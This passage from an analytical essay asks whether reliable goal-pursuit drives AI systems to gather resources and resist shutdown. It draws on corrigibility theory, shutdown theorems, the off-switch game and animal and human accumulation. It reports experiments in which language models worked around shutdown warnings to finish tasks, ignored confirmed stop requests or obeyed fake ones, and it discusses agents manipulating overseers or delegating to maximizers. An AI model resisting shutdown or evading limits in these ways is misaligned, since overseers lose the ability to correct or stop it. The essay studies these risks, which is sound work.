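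Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs and the raw logs, but no overall failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the patterns, because failures start at different steps and can favour either objective. That justifies not relying on average curves, but a count of failed runs would still have shown how common the failures were.

They describe these failures as resembling a runaway optimizer. Their hypotheses include that models fall back on maximizing when uncertain and that models imitate their own earlier answers. The run that ended near 11,000 fits the imitation hypothesis well. Its larger answers went 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325, with occasional small answers in between, as if the model were continuing a number sequence. An agent good at maximizing its total reward would have stopped, because the penalties were much larger than the gains.

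The runaway runs are therefore poor evidence that reliable steering leads to expansion, since the models consumed too much after they had stopped steering towards the target. Their instructions also included "optimise for the best rewards", and consumption earned points of its own, so staying in range was not the only goal. In the potato game, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and GPT-4o mini too little. But the results do undermine the assumption that a model which understands a limit will keep to it throughout a long task.

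*SimulCost* (2026), a more recent benchmark, also found models that didn't stop at a good enough result. In it, language models choose settings for physics simulations, and every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that models sometimes reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, even though their instructions said that all attempts counted. In other cases, models accepted a result too soon and missed cheaper solutions. The experts concluded that the models were poor at judging when a result was good enough to stop.

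Neither set of tests let the models take resources from anyone else. In the homeostasis games, food was unlimited, so overconsumption lowered only the model's own score.

### What a limit costs, and whether it lasts

For an easy task, settling for good enough makes failure only slightly more likely. A machine that stops at exactly a 99 per cent chance of success will fail on about ten of 1,000 batches of mugs, while one that stops at 99.9 per cent will fail on about one. If ten failures are too many, its owner can raise the standard without asking for the highest possible chance.

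Hard tasks are more of a problem, especially for quantilizers. Barnett and Gillen call a task hard if only a tiny fraction of possible plans would work. Suppose one in a million plans in the trusted distribution would produce a cure for some disease. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would find a cure once in 10,000 tries, which is 100 times better than picking at random but far too rarely to count as robust steering. To succeed nearly every time, it would need *q* to be about one in a million, and its expected harm could then be up to a million times that of the trusted distribution. A disastrous plan that people would choose once in a billion times could come up once in 1,000.

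This tradeoff applies to a system that has to find the answer alone in one draw. If people can easily test many proposals and reject the bad ones, each draw doesn't need to be as reliable. The tradeoff also depends on the distribution, since a cure that is one in a million among all plans might be one in a hundred among plans from experienced researchers.

A limit is more likely to last if the agent's goal counts exceeding it as failure, as homeostatic goals do, than if the goal merely stops rewarding more. Suppose the mug machine's goal is to make at least 100 mugs, and it considers replacing itself with a machine that makes as many as possible. The replacement would almost certainly make at least 100, so it would be an acceptable successor under the original goal. If the goal is to make between 100 and 110 mugs, the replacement would make too many, which gives the machine a reason to reject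 it. A reader made a similar point to Armstrong using a target of between eight and 11 paperclips.

The same reasoning applies to resources. A goal might require 100 to 110 mugs made from at most 50 kilograms of clay. If the limit covers only clay that the machine uses itself, the machine can give the job to a helper that uses a tonne. Extending the limit to anyone working for the machine would make it fail if it used that helper. Someone would still have to define "working for the machine" and add limits on electricity, money and whatever else the helper might take. Armstrong thought that only exceptionally well-programmed rules could stop a satisficer from becoming a maximizer or using some variant of that strategy.

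Quantilizers have some protection against delegating to a maximizer. MIRI points out that delegating this way may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing the job to a powerful maximizer is very unusual under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the maximizer would perform. This protection would weaken if people began delegating to maximizers themselves, because doing so would then be more likely under a distribution based on their behaviour.

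## When does robustness extend to resisting shutdown?

These limits don't settle whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Robustness covers only a particular set of disturbances, and shutdown may not be among them, although Step 4 of the argument treats it as one more obstacle that a steerer will get around.

### Disturbing the work and disturbing the machine

A cellar pump switches on when a float rises and off when it falls. It keeps the floor dry in drizzle, in a storm or after a burst pipe, up to the capacity of its motor. If someone turns the pump off at the wall, the float still rises but nothing happens, because the switch has disabled the only thing in the cellar that can correct the water level.

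A machine that only corrects errors after they occur can't undo its own shutdown, because by then it isn't running. To withstand shutdown, it needs a way to act beforehand or a part that keeps working afterwards. A stronger motor makes the pump more robust to rain but provides neither of these. Flint's robot has the same weakness. It can lift a ball over a barrier, but a cut wire disables it.

Rohin Shah's comment on Flint's essay was part of a short argument about AI risk. Shah suggested that as AI systems become more general, people will use them for more valuable tasks. He also suggested that the systems will become robust to more disturbances, "possibly including" attempts to turn them off, and that some may be steering towards targets nobody intended. The "possibly" is needed because a system can become robust to more disturbances without resisting shutdown. For example, a pump can gain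 a bigger motor, a better float and a self-cleaning filter and still stop when someone switches it off at the wall.

Designers also have reasons to protect the machinery. Another reader of the essay pointed out that people want an AI to keep working when a server fails or its code contains a small bug, and Flint agreed. Such protection can accidentally extend to resisting shutdown. Many computer systems include a supervisor program that restarts any program that stops. If an operator stops a program but forgets about the supervisor, the program starts again, even though no part of the system values staying on. The operator can usually stop the supervisor too, because its designers included a command for that.

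### What could connect the two

A system might also learn to protect itself. This is more likely if it models itself as part of the world and if its skill at getting around obstacles carries over to new ones.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, which doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them. If an agent knows about its off-switch and can interfere with it, whether it shuts down depends partly on what the agent wants.

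Knowing that shutdown would prevent an outcome, and being able to resist it, still doesn't give a system a reason to resist. A train driver may be very good at coping with ice, faulty doors and late passengers, yet she stops at a red signal even though she knows it will make her late and she could drive past it. Soares expects a sufficiently general problem-solver to treat a supervisor like any other obstacle, but the driver learned in training that red signals are instructions.

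Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. He thinks AI systems can generalize as people do. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one. An agent might likewise infer from related experience that it should honour a request to shut down.

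Whether an agent's robustness extends to resisting shutdown depends on what its training contained. An agent that has overcome thousands of obstacles but never received a request to stop has had little chance to learn that it shouldn't treat such a request as another obstacle. Thorstad accepts that it would be sensible to include many such requests in training.

### A job that someone might stop

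Suppose a machine finishes a job 95 per cent of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will shut it down first. If it does nothing to prevent the shutdown, it finishes 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of the time.

The machine already succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, so if that is all it has to do, it has no reason to interfere with shutdown. If it has to succeed 90 per cent of the time, it falls short, and reducing the chance of shutdown would help. A maximizer has a reason to interfere whenever the 9.5 percentage points it could gain outweigh the drawbacks of interfering.

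Interfering could also alarm people and lead them to shut the machine down. The table assumes that interference otherwise works perfectly and costs nothing.

| Chance that interfering leads to shutdown | Success rate if the machine interferes | Machine that needs 80% | Machine that needs 90% | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1% | No reason to interfere | Reason to interfere | Interferes |
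| 7% | 88.4% | No reason to interfere | Falls short either way | Interferes |
| 15% | 80.8% | No reason to interfere | Falls short either way | Leaves the button alone |

The machine that needs an 80 per cent chance of success might interfere with the button anyway if it picks at random among acceptable plans, as some satisficers do. The machine that needs 90 per cent may be able to reach it without interfering. If the risk of shutdown is constant over time and the machine can do the job twice as fast, it will succeed 90.1 per cent of the time with the button left alone.

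If people try to shut a machine down during a tenth of its jobs and every attempt succeeds, the machine can finish at most 90 per cent of its jobs. So if it finishes 95 per cent, it must have survived some of those attempts. This inference from reliability to surviving shutdown is valid only when the record includes shutdown attempts, so a 95 per cent completion rate provides no such evidence if nobody tried to stop the machine.

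The reason to interfere with the button disappears if we count only the runs in which nobody presses it, as with the blender's hundred mornings. In 1,000 runs, people would leave the machine running in 900, and it would finish 855 of those, or 95 per cent. Preventing the presses in the other 100 runs would not improve that rate.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, generalizes the calculation. Let *X* be the expected success if nobody intervenes, *v* the chance that somebody does, and *L* the average loss when they do. Expected success is then:

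*X* − *vL*

In the example, this is 95 − 0.1 × 95 = 85.5. Clark applies the formula to goals that require the agent to keep running, with its objective unchanged, until it finishes.

For an agent with such a goal, a lower *v* is better, other things being equal. But it has an incentive to lower *v* only if it can do so without giving up too much, and it can never gain more than *vL*. If the chance of shutdown were 1 per cent instead of 10, the machine could gain at most 0.95 percentage points. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The argument also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and sees no benefit in people being able to correct it.

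### Preferences that lead to interference

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximizes anything. In his basic model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely. These actions are free and affect nothing except the chance of a press. He assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another one, and that it meets six conditions:

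- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind which of them becomes more likely at the other's expense.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
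- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one.

The conditions are much weaker than utility maximization, but they still require much more than steering. The cellar pump, for example, steers without predicting anything. The machine that needs an 80 per cent success rate may be indifferent between 85.5 and 95 per cent, in which case we can't use the theorem to predict what it will do.

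Thornley also argues that useful agents will usually have a preference about shutdown. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and four in a long run, it must prefer three facts in a short run to three in a long run. Similarly, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run, so it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, and so has a preference about when it shuts down.

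This argument needs another condition, completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley also drops the assumption that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. He proves that an agent willing to accept less now in return for more later will sometimes do so to influence a later shutdown. More patient agents will give up more, which is worrying because long projects require patience.

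An obvious remedy is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, since this would violate the third condition on the list. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough, because people understand so little about what AI systems learn.

### Making the agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already looked for a goal that would make a utility maximizer accept shutdown. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other machines.

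One approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose finishing the job in the earlier example is worth 100 points, so the machine expects 95 if it keeps running. If shutting down is worth nothing, the machine will give up as much as 9.5 points to prevent a press. If shutting down is worth 200, it will try to get someone to press the button. Both incentives disappear only if the reward for shutting down equals the 95 points the machine expects from running.

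That balance is easily upset. If the machine has a stroke of luck that raises the value of continuing, it again has a reason to prevent a press. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI under the eye of someone with a finger on a detonator, and asked what would change if the AI were indifferent to an explosion. Soares and colleagues examine a version of his idea that adjusts the reward for shutdown to suit each action *a*:

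adjustment = E(normal value | no press, *a*) − E(shutdown value | press, *a*)

With the adjustment, the agent does equally well on average whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down when the button is pressed, and that it will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. Before a press, it behaves as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

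Because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, it won't spend any effort on making other machines obey it, even if it writes the software for a whole fleet of construction machines. It may also have a reason to get itself shut down when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent ten points for heads and nothing for tails, so that it expects five points on average. If the agent first arranges for tails to trigger the button, its assumption that nobody presses the button implies that the coin will land heads, so it now expects ten.

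The same problem affects the machine judged only on runs without a press. If the machine could get itself switched off in the 45 runs that were going to fail, those runs would no longer count, and it would succeed in all 855 that remained. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

For some targets, shutdown isn't an obstacle. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such an AI would press its own off-button if it gained access to it. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that an AI without such access might manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it appears.

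### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes dropping completeness, so that the agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer five facts to four if both runs were short or both were long, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. Slightly improving one of them wouldn't create a preference either, so the agent would have no reason to sacrifice anything to make shutdown come earlier or later.

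Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds, as Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins efficiently for whatever time they had, and chose at random how long to run. By the researchers' measures, the agents did nearly as well as possible at both.

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or extend the run and collect 99. An ordinary agent always extends the run and collects 99 coins. One that chooses between the two lengths with equal probability collects 50 on average, and the gap widens as the longer run becomes more valuable. If a steerer chose this way and could reach its target only in the longer run, it would fail half the time. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem, and argues that developers should establish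 how serious shutdown resistance is before accepting such a loss. The loss would be small for an agent that rarely had control over how long it ran.

### When a press carries information

So far, pressing the off switch has only ended the job. But people usually switch a machine off for a reason, and that reason may be relevant to the machine's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

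Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −8. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, proposing the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop a bad plan. The robot should therefore leave its off-switch working.

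The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, proposing it is worth 6 − 9.2*e*. This is better than acting immediately as long as *e* is below about 35 per cent. But if the robot is certain that the plan is good, even a small chance of a mistake is a reason to bypass her. For example, the paper says that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

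Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it is no more likely to strike when the plan is bad. If it struck half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4. The robot therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from a sensible person. Its target is a good outcome for her, and she helps it reach that target by switching it off when the plan is bad.

A machine that is certain of its target may still benefit from being shut down. Clark points out that overseers might catch mistakes in how it carries out the work. If they repair the machine and restart it, they may save a task that was about to fail.

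In his reply to Thornley, Thorstad builds on the off-switch game to argue that a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat the thing than not, but if he asks the dog to drop it, the dog would rather do that. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. A request to shut down could change those preferences by warning the agent that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that cared about people's wishes would also see carrying on after being told to stop as different from carrying on when no one had asked it to stop.

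This is a good objection to applying the theorem to every capable agent, but it depends on what the agent cares about. A steerer with a single target and no concern for people's wishes would have no such conditional preference. The objection also works best once the request has arrived. A dog that always drops things when told may still learn to swallow them before anyone notices. Similarly, an agent could act early to make a request less likely. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects an agent to be so indifferent to people needs to argue for that separately.

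### Tests on language models

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

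How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task and had unclear guidance about whether the task or the shutdown came first. The results still give some support to step 4, because the unfinished task was enough to make some models work around a shutdown.

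*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested six kinds of behaviour, including shutdown evasion, in 76 written scenarios. When a short addition to the prompt favoured finishing the task at all costs, one model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, endorsed or carried out such behaviour in 82 per cent of its answers. When the addition instead required the model to accept being overridden, the rate was 3 per cent.

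In a larger test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of partly completed programming work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. Some models kept working even after confirming that a request was genuine, and wrote that they wanted to finish their work.

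When the models could not check who had sent the request, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had hidden in its files. Whether a model should stop depends on who is asking, as in the off-switch game.

Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only how models respond after receiving a request. A model that had discouraged its operator from ever sending one would have counted as fully compliant.

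## What do people and animals show about gathering resources?

Tests on language models usually last minutes or hours, in scenarios that researchers wrote. Animals have to stay fed, warm and alive for years in conditions nobody arranged, and people and states pursue goals over decades. Animals, people and states all steer robustly over some range of conditions, so they offer a separate check on step 3 of the argument. If reliability alone led to accumulation, animals and people that reliably get what they need should keep gathering more.

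### Eating until full

In *Theory of Feeding Strategies* (1971), the ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished two ways feeding can help an animal reproduce successfully. An energy maximizer does best by taking in as much energy as it can in the time available. A time minimizer has a fixed energy requirement and does best by meeting it quickly, which leaves more time for hiding, resting or finding a mate.

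Suppose an animal needs 100 units of energy a day, and food becomes so plentiful that it can gather 20 units an hour instead of ten. A time minimizer then feeds for five hours instead of ten, while an energy maximizer still feeds for ten hours and takes in 200 units. Both benefit from finding food efficiently, so skilful feeding alone doesn't reveal which kind an animal is. An animal's strategy may also change with the seasons. *An application of upscaled optimal foraging theory using hidden Markov modelling* compared how muskoxen divided their time with the predictions of several strategies, and the predictions for maximizing intake fitted better in the snow-free summer than in winter.

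Many animals spend little time feeding. Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, explained this with a model in which an animal feeds like a thermostat, starting when it is hungry and stopping when it is full, without optimizing anything. In a two-state version of this idea, in any hour a hungry animal has a 50 per cent chance of finding a meal and a full one has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry. In the long run, the animal spends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 per cent, of its time looking for food. If the chance of finding a meal falls to 25 per cent, this share rises to 29 per cent. When food is plentiful, the animal rests more instead of building up a larger store.

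Field evidence suggests that many animals do get full. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are “full and lazy”*, compared the energy needs of 16 bird and mammal species with how much they killed, and estimated that they were satiated 88 per cent of the time on average. This is partly because most animals take longer to digest a meal than to catch and eat it. Sloths are an extreme case. *The behaviour and activity budgets of two sympatric sloths* found that wild three-toed sloths were inactive 85.5 per cent of the time and two-toed sloths 72.6 per cent.

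Some of this idleness may be useful, since a resting animal saves energy and may be harder for a predator to notice. *The Birth of the Mammalian Sleep* points out that zoologists often can't find a function for an animal's rest, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. Whatever the reason for resting, the animal has stopped gathering food.

A defender of the argument could still say that a lion stops hunting only because it can't store the meat, which would soon rot or attract hyenas. Fat is a better test because a bird can store it in its own body.

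### Why birds stay thin

A small bird can burn much of its fat on a single winter night and find little to eat the next day, yet birds carry much less fat than they could. The ecologist Steven Lima, in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* (1986), explained this as a tradeoff. Fat protects a bird from starvation, but a heavier bird takes off more slowly and is easier for a hawk to catch.

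Suppose a bird with no fat has a 32 per cent chance of starving over the winter, and each half gram of fat halves that chance. Where there are hawks, each half gram also adds 3 percentage points to the risk of dying from other causes. Without hawks, it still adds 0.8 points, because a heavier bird needs more food and is more likely to injure itself. The table adds the risk of starving to the risk of dying from other causes.

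| Fat carried | Risk of starving | Total risk with hawks | Total risk without hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 16% | 19% | 16.8% |
| 1 g | 8% | 14% | 9.6% |
| 1.5 g | 4% | **13%** | 6.4% |
| 2 g | 2% | 14% | 5.2% |
| 2.5 g | 1% | 16% | **5%** |
| 3 g | 0.5% | 18.5% | 5.3% |

The safest amount of fat is 1.5 grams with hawks and 2.5 grams without them. If food becomes less reliable and the risk of starving doubles at every weight, the safest amount rises by half a gram in both cases. So even a bird that cared only about surviving the winter would stop adding fat at some point, just as the machine with risky spare parts stopped at nine.

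A real change of about this size occurred in England after pesticides wiped out sparrowhawks across much of the centre and east in the late 1950s. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) describes how great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, gained an average of 0.9 grams, about 5 per cent of their lean weight. Researchers had weighed many of the same birds repeatedly, so they knew that individuals were getting heavier. When the hawks returned in the 1970s, the tits lost the weight. The same pattern appeared in other parts of Britain where the hawks had vanished, but not where they had stayed.

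*Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* suggests instead that tits lost weight because they need less fat in milder winters. Milder winters may explain some of the later decline, but not why tits gained weight when hawks disappeared, or why this gain depended on where the hawks had been.

*Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* (Ydenberg, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar change in dunlins, small shorebirds that winter on the Fraser estuary in British Columbia. After peregrine falcons recovered, the dunlins weighed an average of about 2.4 grams less than in the 1970s. The difference was about 4 grams in November and disappeared by late March, when few falcons were about. The dunlins also began to spend high tide flying over open water, where falcons could not ambush them. In January 2006 they did this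 for an average of 2.8 hours a day. They were using more energy while storing less of it, presumably because falcons had become a greater danger than hunger. Ydenberg and colleagues caution that the evidence is correlational and that other things on the estuary may also have changed.

High rank, a kind of power, can also reduce an animal's need for fat by giving it better access to food. Brodin describes flocks of willow tits in which dominant birds, which feed first, carried about half a gram less fat than subordinates. When researchers removed the dominant birds, the subordinates' fat dropped to the same level.

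### Unreliable food and predictable winters

Uncertainty does make some animals store more. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers took food away from starlings at random times. In four of the experiments, the birds gained about 3 per cent in weight within a week. In one of these, they gained weight despite eating about 13 per cent less, apparently by using less energy. In a longer experiment, the birds that gained weight also regrew feathers more slowly and showed signs of faster ageing, so building the extra reserve probably left less for maintaining their bodies.

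Not all species respond this way. Zebra finches showed no such gain, and starlings lost weight when researchers cut their feeding time by 40 per cent. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, exposed 56 captive great tits to a period of scarce, unpredictable food and a period of apparent danger from predators. Neither changed the birds' weight, but when food was scarce, their resting metabolism fell by about 7 per cent in less than a week. They coped by needing less energy, an option that step 3 leaves out.

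Animals can also manage with smaller reserves when they can predict shortages. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*, gave some starlings an hour-long visual signal before each loss of food. For other starlings, the signal was unrelated to the losses. The birds with a reliable warning lost less weight while the food was gone, and ate less and gained less when it came back.

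Some birds prepare for winter food shortages months ahead. Brodin reports that a willow tit may hide 50,000 or more food items in a year. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* notes that black-capped chickadees hoard more as the days get shorter, so a seasonal cue can trigger hoarding before food runs out. Daw, Beheim and Wascher (2025), in *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids*, say that food storage has evolved many times because it helps animals withstand changes in supply. That it evolved repeatedly in unrelated animals is good evidence for a tendency to gather resources.

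But great tits and blue tits live through similar winters and store no food. They roam over a larger area than hoarders and eat almost anything they find. The most specialized hoarders need a good memory for places, and their hippocampus (a brain region involved in spatial memory) is about twice as large, relative to body weight, as a non-hoarder's. They also have to keep other birds out of their territory and hide food from thieves. Great tits seem better at solving new problems. Brodin collected 90 reliable public reports of unusual feeding behaviour in Sweden, and 20 of them were about birds pecking or drumming on windows. Great tits have learned that this gets people to refill an empty feeder.

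People save for bad years in much the same way, and economists call the part of their saving that is due to uncertainty precautionary. Suppose someone earns £30,000 this year and can carry savings over to next year without interest. The value she gets from spending is its logarithm, so an extra pound matters less to her when she is already spending a lot. If she is certain to earn £30,000 again, she saves nothing. If next year's income is equally likely to be £15,000 or £45,000, she should save *s* thousand pounds, where:

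1/(30 − *s*) = ½ × 1/(15 + *s*) + ½ × 1/(45 + *s*)

The left side is the value of one more pound this year, and the right side is its expected value next year. Solving the equation gives savings of about £3,400. If the two possible incomes are £3,000 and £57,000, savings rise to about £9,300. Her average income is the same in all three cases, so uncertainty alone makes her save. She maximizes expected value and never decides what counts as enough, but she saves a limited amount because saving means spending less now.

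In *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), the economist Christopher Carroll extended this reasoning to saving over many years. In his model, impatient people with uncertain incomes aim for a certain ratio of wealth to income, saving when they are below it and spending when they are above it. In *The Importance of Business Owners in Assessing the Size of Precautionary Savings* (2010), Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues estimated that precaution explains less than a tenth of American household wealth. People must therefore accumulate most of their wealth for other reasons, such as to fund their retirement or provide for their children.

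### When other people can ask for a share

Some people store very little. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return societies, whose members eat what they gather within hours or days, from delayed-return societies, which invest in things like boats, fish traps, stored food or herds. His examples of immediate-return societies include the Hadza of Tanzania and the Mbuti of the Congo. In the 1960s, Marshall Sahlins had called foragers "the original affluent society" because they seemed to want little and to meet those wants by working only a few hours a day. Critics replied that the estimates of working time often left out tasks such as preparing food.

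Woodburn's foragers show that people can live for generations without accumulating goods, but they may still want more. Anyone with more than they need can expect others in the camp to demand some of it, which anthropologists call demand sharing. If a hunter brings 40 kilograms of meat to a camp of 20 people who share equally, he keeps 2 kilograms. Catching twice as much would bring him only 2 kilograms more, so he has little reason to keep hunting even if he wants more meat.

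A recent experiment supports this explanation. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) describes a game in which Hadza players could give items to a partner or take items from them. Among players who started with more than their partner, 40.9 per cent shared and 30 per cent took more. Among those who started with less, 58.8 per cent took from their partner, often more than they needed to draw level. The most common choice overall was to take everything. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, concludes that taking does more than giving to produce equality. Hadza people therefore stop accumulating largely because others take from them.

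What people can store also matters. Stibbard-Hawkes found that Hadza think very differently about sharing cash or grain than about sharing meat, and that those with more experience of markets and farming were slightly more willing to accept inequality. A passage in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* goes further, claiming that a delay between work and its results makes hierarchy necessary because someone has to control the assets in the meantime.

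*The Evolution of Equality* (2024) disputes that foraging always leads to equality. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, challenge the common assumption that until about 12,000 years ago everyone lived in small, mobile, fairly equal bands. Hawkes, in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, points out that a lack of wealth can't be enough to prevent hierarchy, since males form dominance hierarchies in all the great apes. A chimpanzee can seek rank without storing anything, so a lack of possessions is poor evidence that an animal doesn't seek power.

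### Working after there is enough

In modern economies, people can keep nearly everything they save, so they have more opportunity to accumulate. Taxi drivers seemed to be a clear case of people who stop when they have enough. Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* that drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour, which suggested that they went home once they reached a daily income target. A driver with such a target gives up income by working longest on the days that pay least per hour.

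Errors in the records could produce the same pattern. Suppose a driver earns $200 in 10 hours, or $20 an hour. If the record wrongly shows 8 hours, he seems to have earned $25 an hour and gone home early. If it shows 12, he seems to have earned less than $17 an hour and stayed out late. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

The economist Henry Farber reached a different conclusion in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005). He found that a driver's decision to stop depended mainly on how long he had been working. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), Farber analysed New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more. New drivers who did this less were more likely to quit. Thakral and Tô partly revived the older view in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*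 (2021), finding that extra income made drivers more likely to stop, especially if they had earned it recently.

Taxi drivers are therefore weak evidence that people have a fixed idea of how much is enough. Farber's drivers do still go home, because they get tired and have other uses for their time. And even a strict daily target wouldn't limit what a driver accumulates over a lifetime, since he can start again the next morning.

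Other experiments show people earning more than they can use. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes studies by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which people listened to pleasant music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They had to eat the chocolates on the spot or leave them behind. People who earned a chocolate for every 20 noises earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. They listened to about 214 noises, though 86 would have earned them the chocolates they ate. People who needed 120 noises per chocolate listened to about 300 and earned only 2.5 chocolates.

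Hsee and colleagues called this mindless accumulation, meaning that people worked until they were tired instead of until they had enough. In a second study, people earned jokes and had to read them all within three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, but people earned 11.3 on average. Another group, who first thought about how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and were happier. According to Big Think, researchers in a third experiment told people when they had earned 12 chocolates, then told some of them that they could not earn any more.

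These results count against the idea that people naturally stop when they have enough. But they don't support step 3 either, because the extra chocolates were of no use. People kept earning out of habit or inattention, and thinking about the goal made them earn less. Hsee says the experiments may not apply directly to real life, where money can be saved and many people enjoy their jobs.

People differ in how much they say they want. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. But between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. They tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence.

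People don't have to act on their survey answers, and someone who got $10 million might find a use for $20 million. Economists also cited work by Richard Easterlin, who had found that people's wants grow with their incomes. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the American data he had used, covering 11,865 people over 16 years, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain acknowledges that the main question covered only ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, so someone who had all ten might still have wanted something else, such as a yacht. But when people were asked more broadly whether they wanted a lot of money or a job that pays much more than average, only about half said yes.

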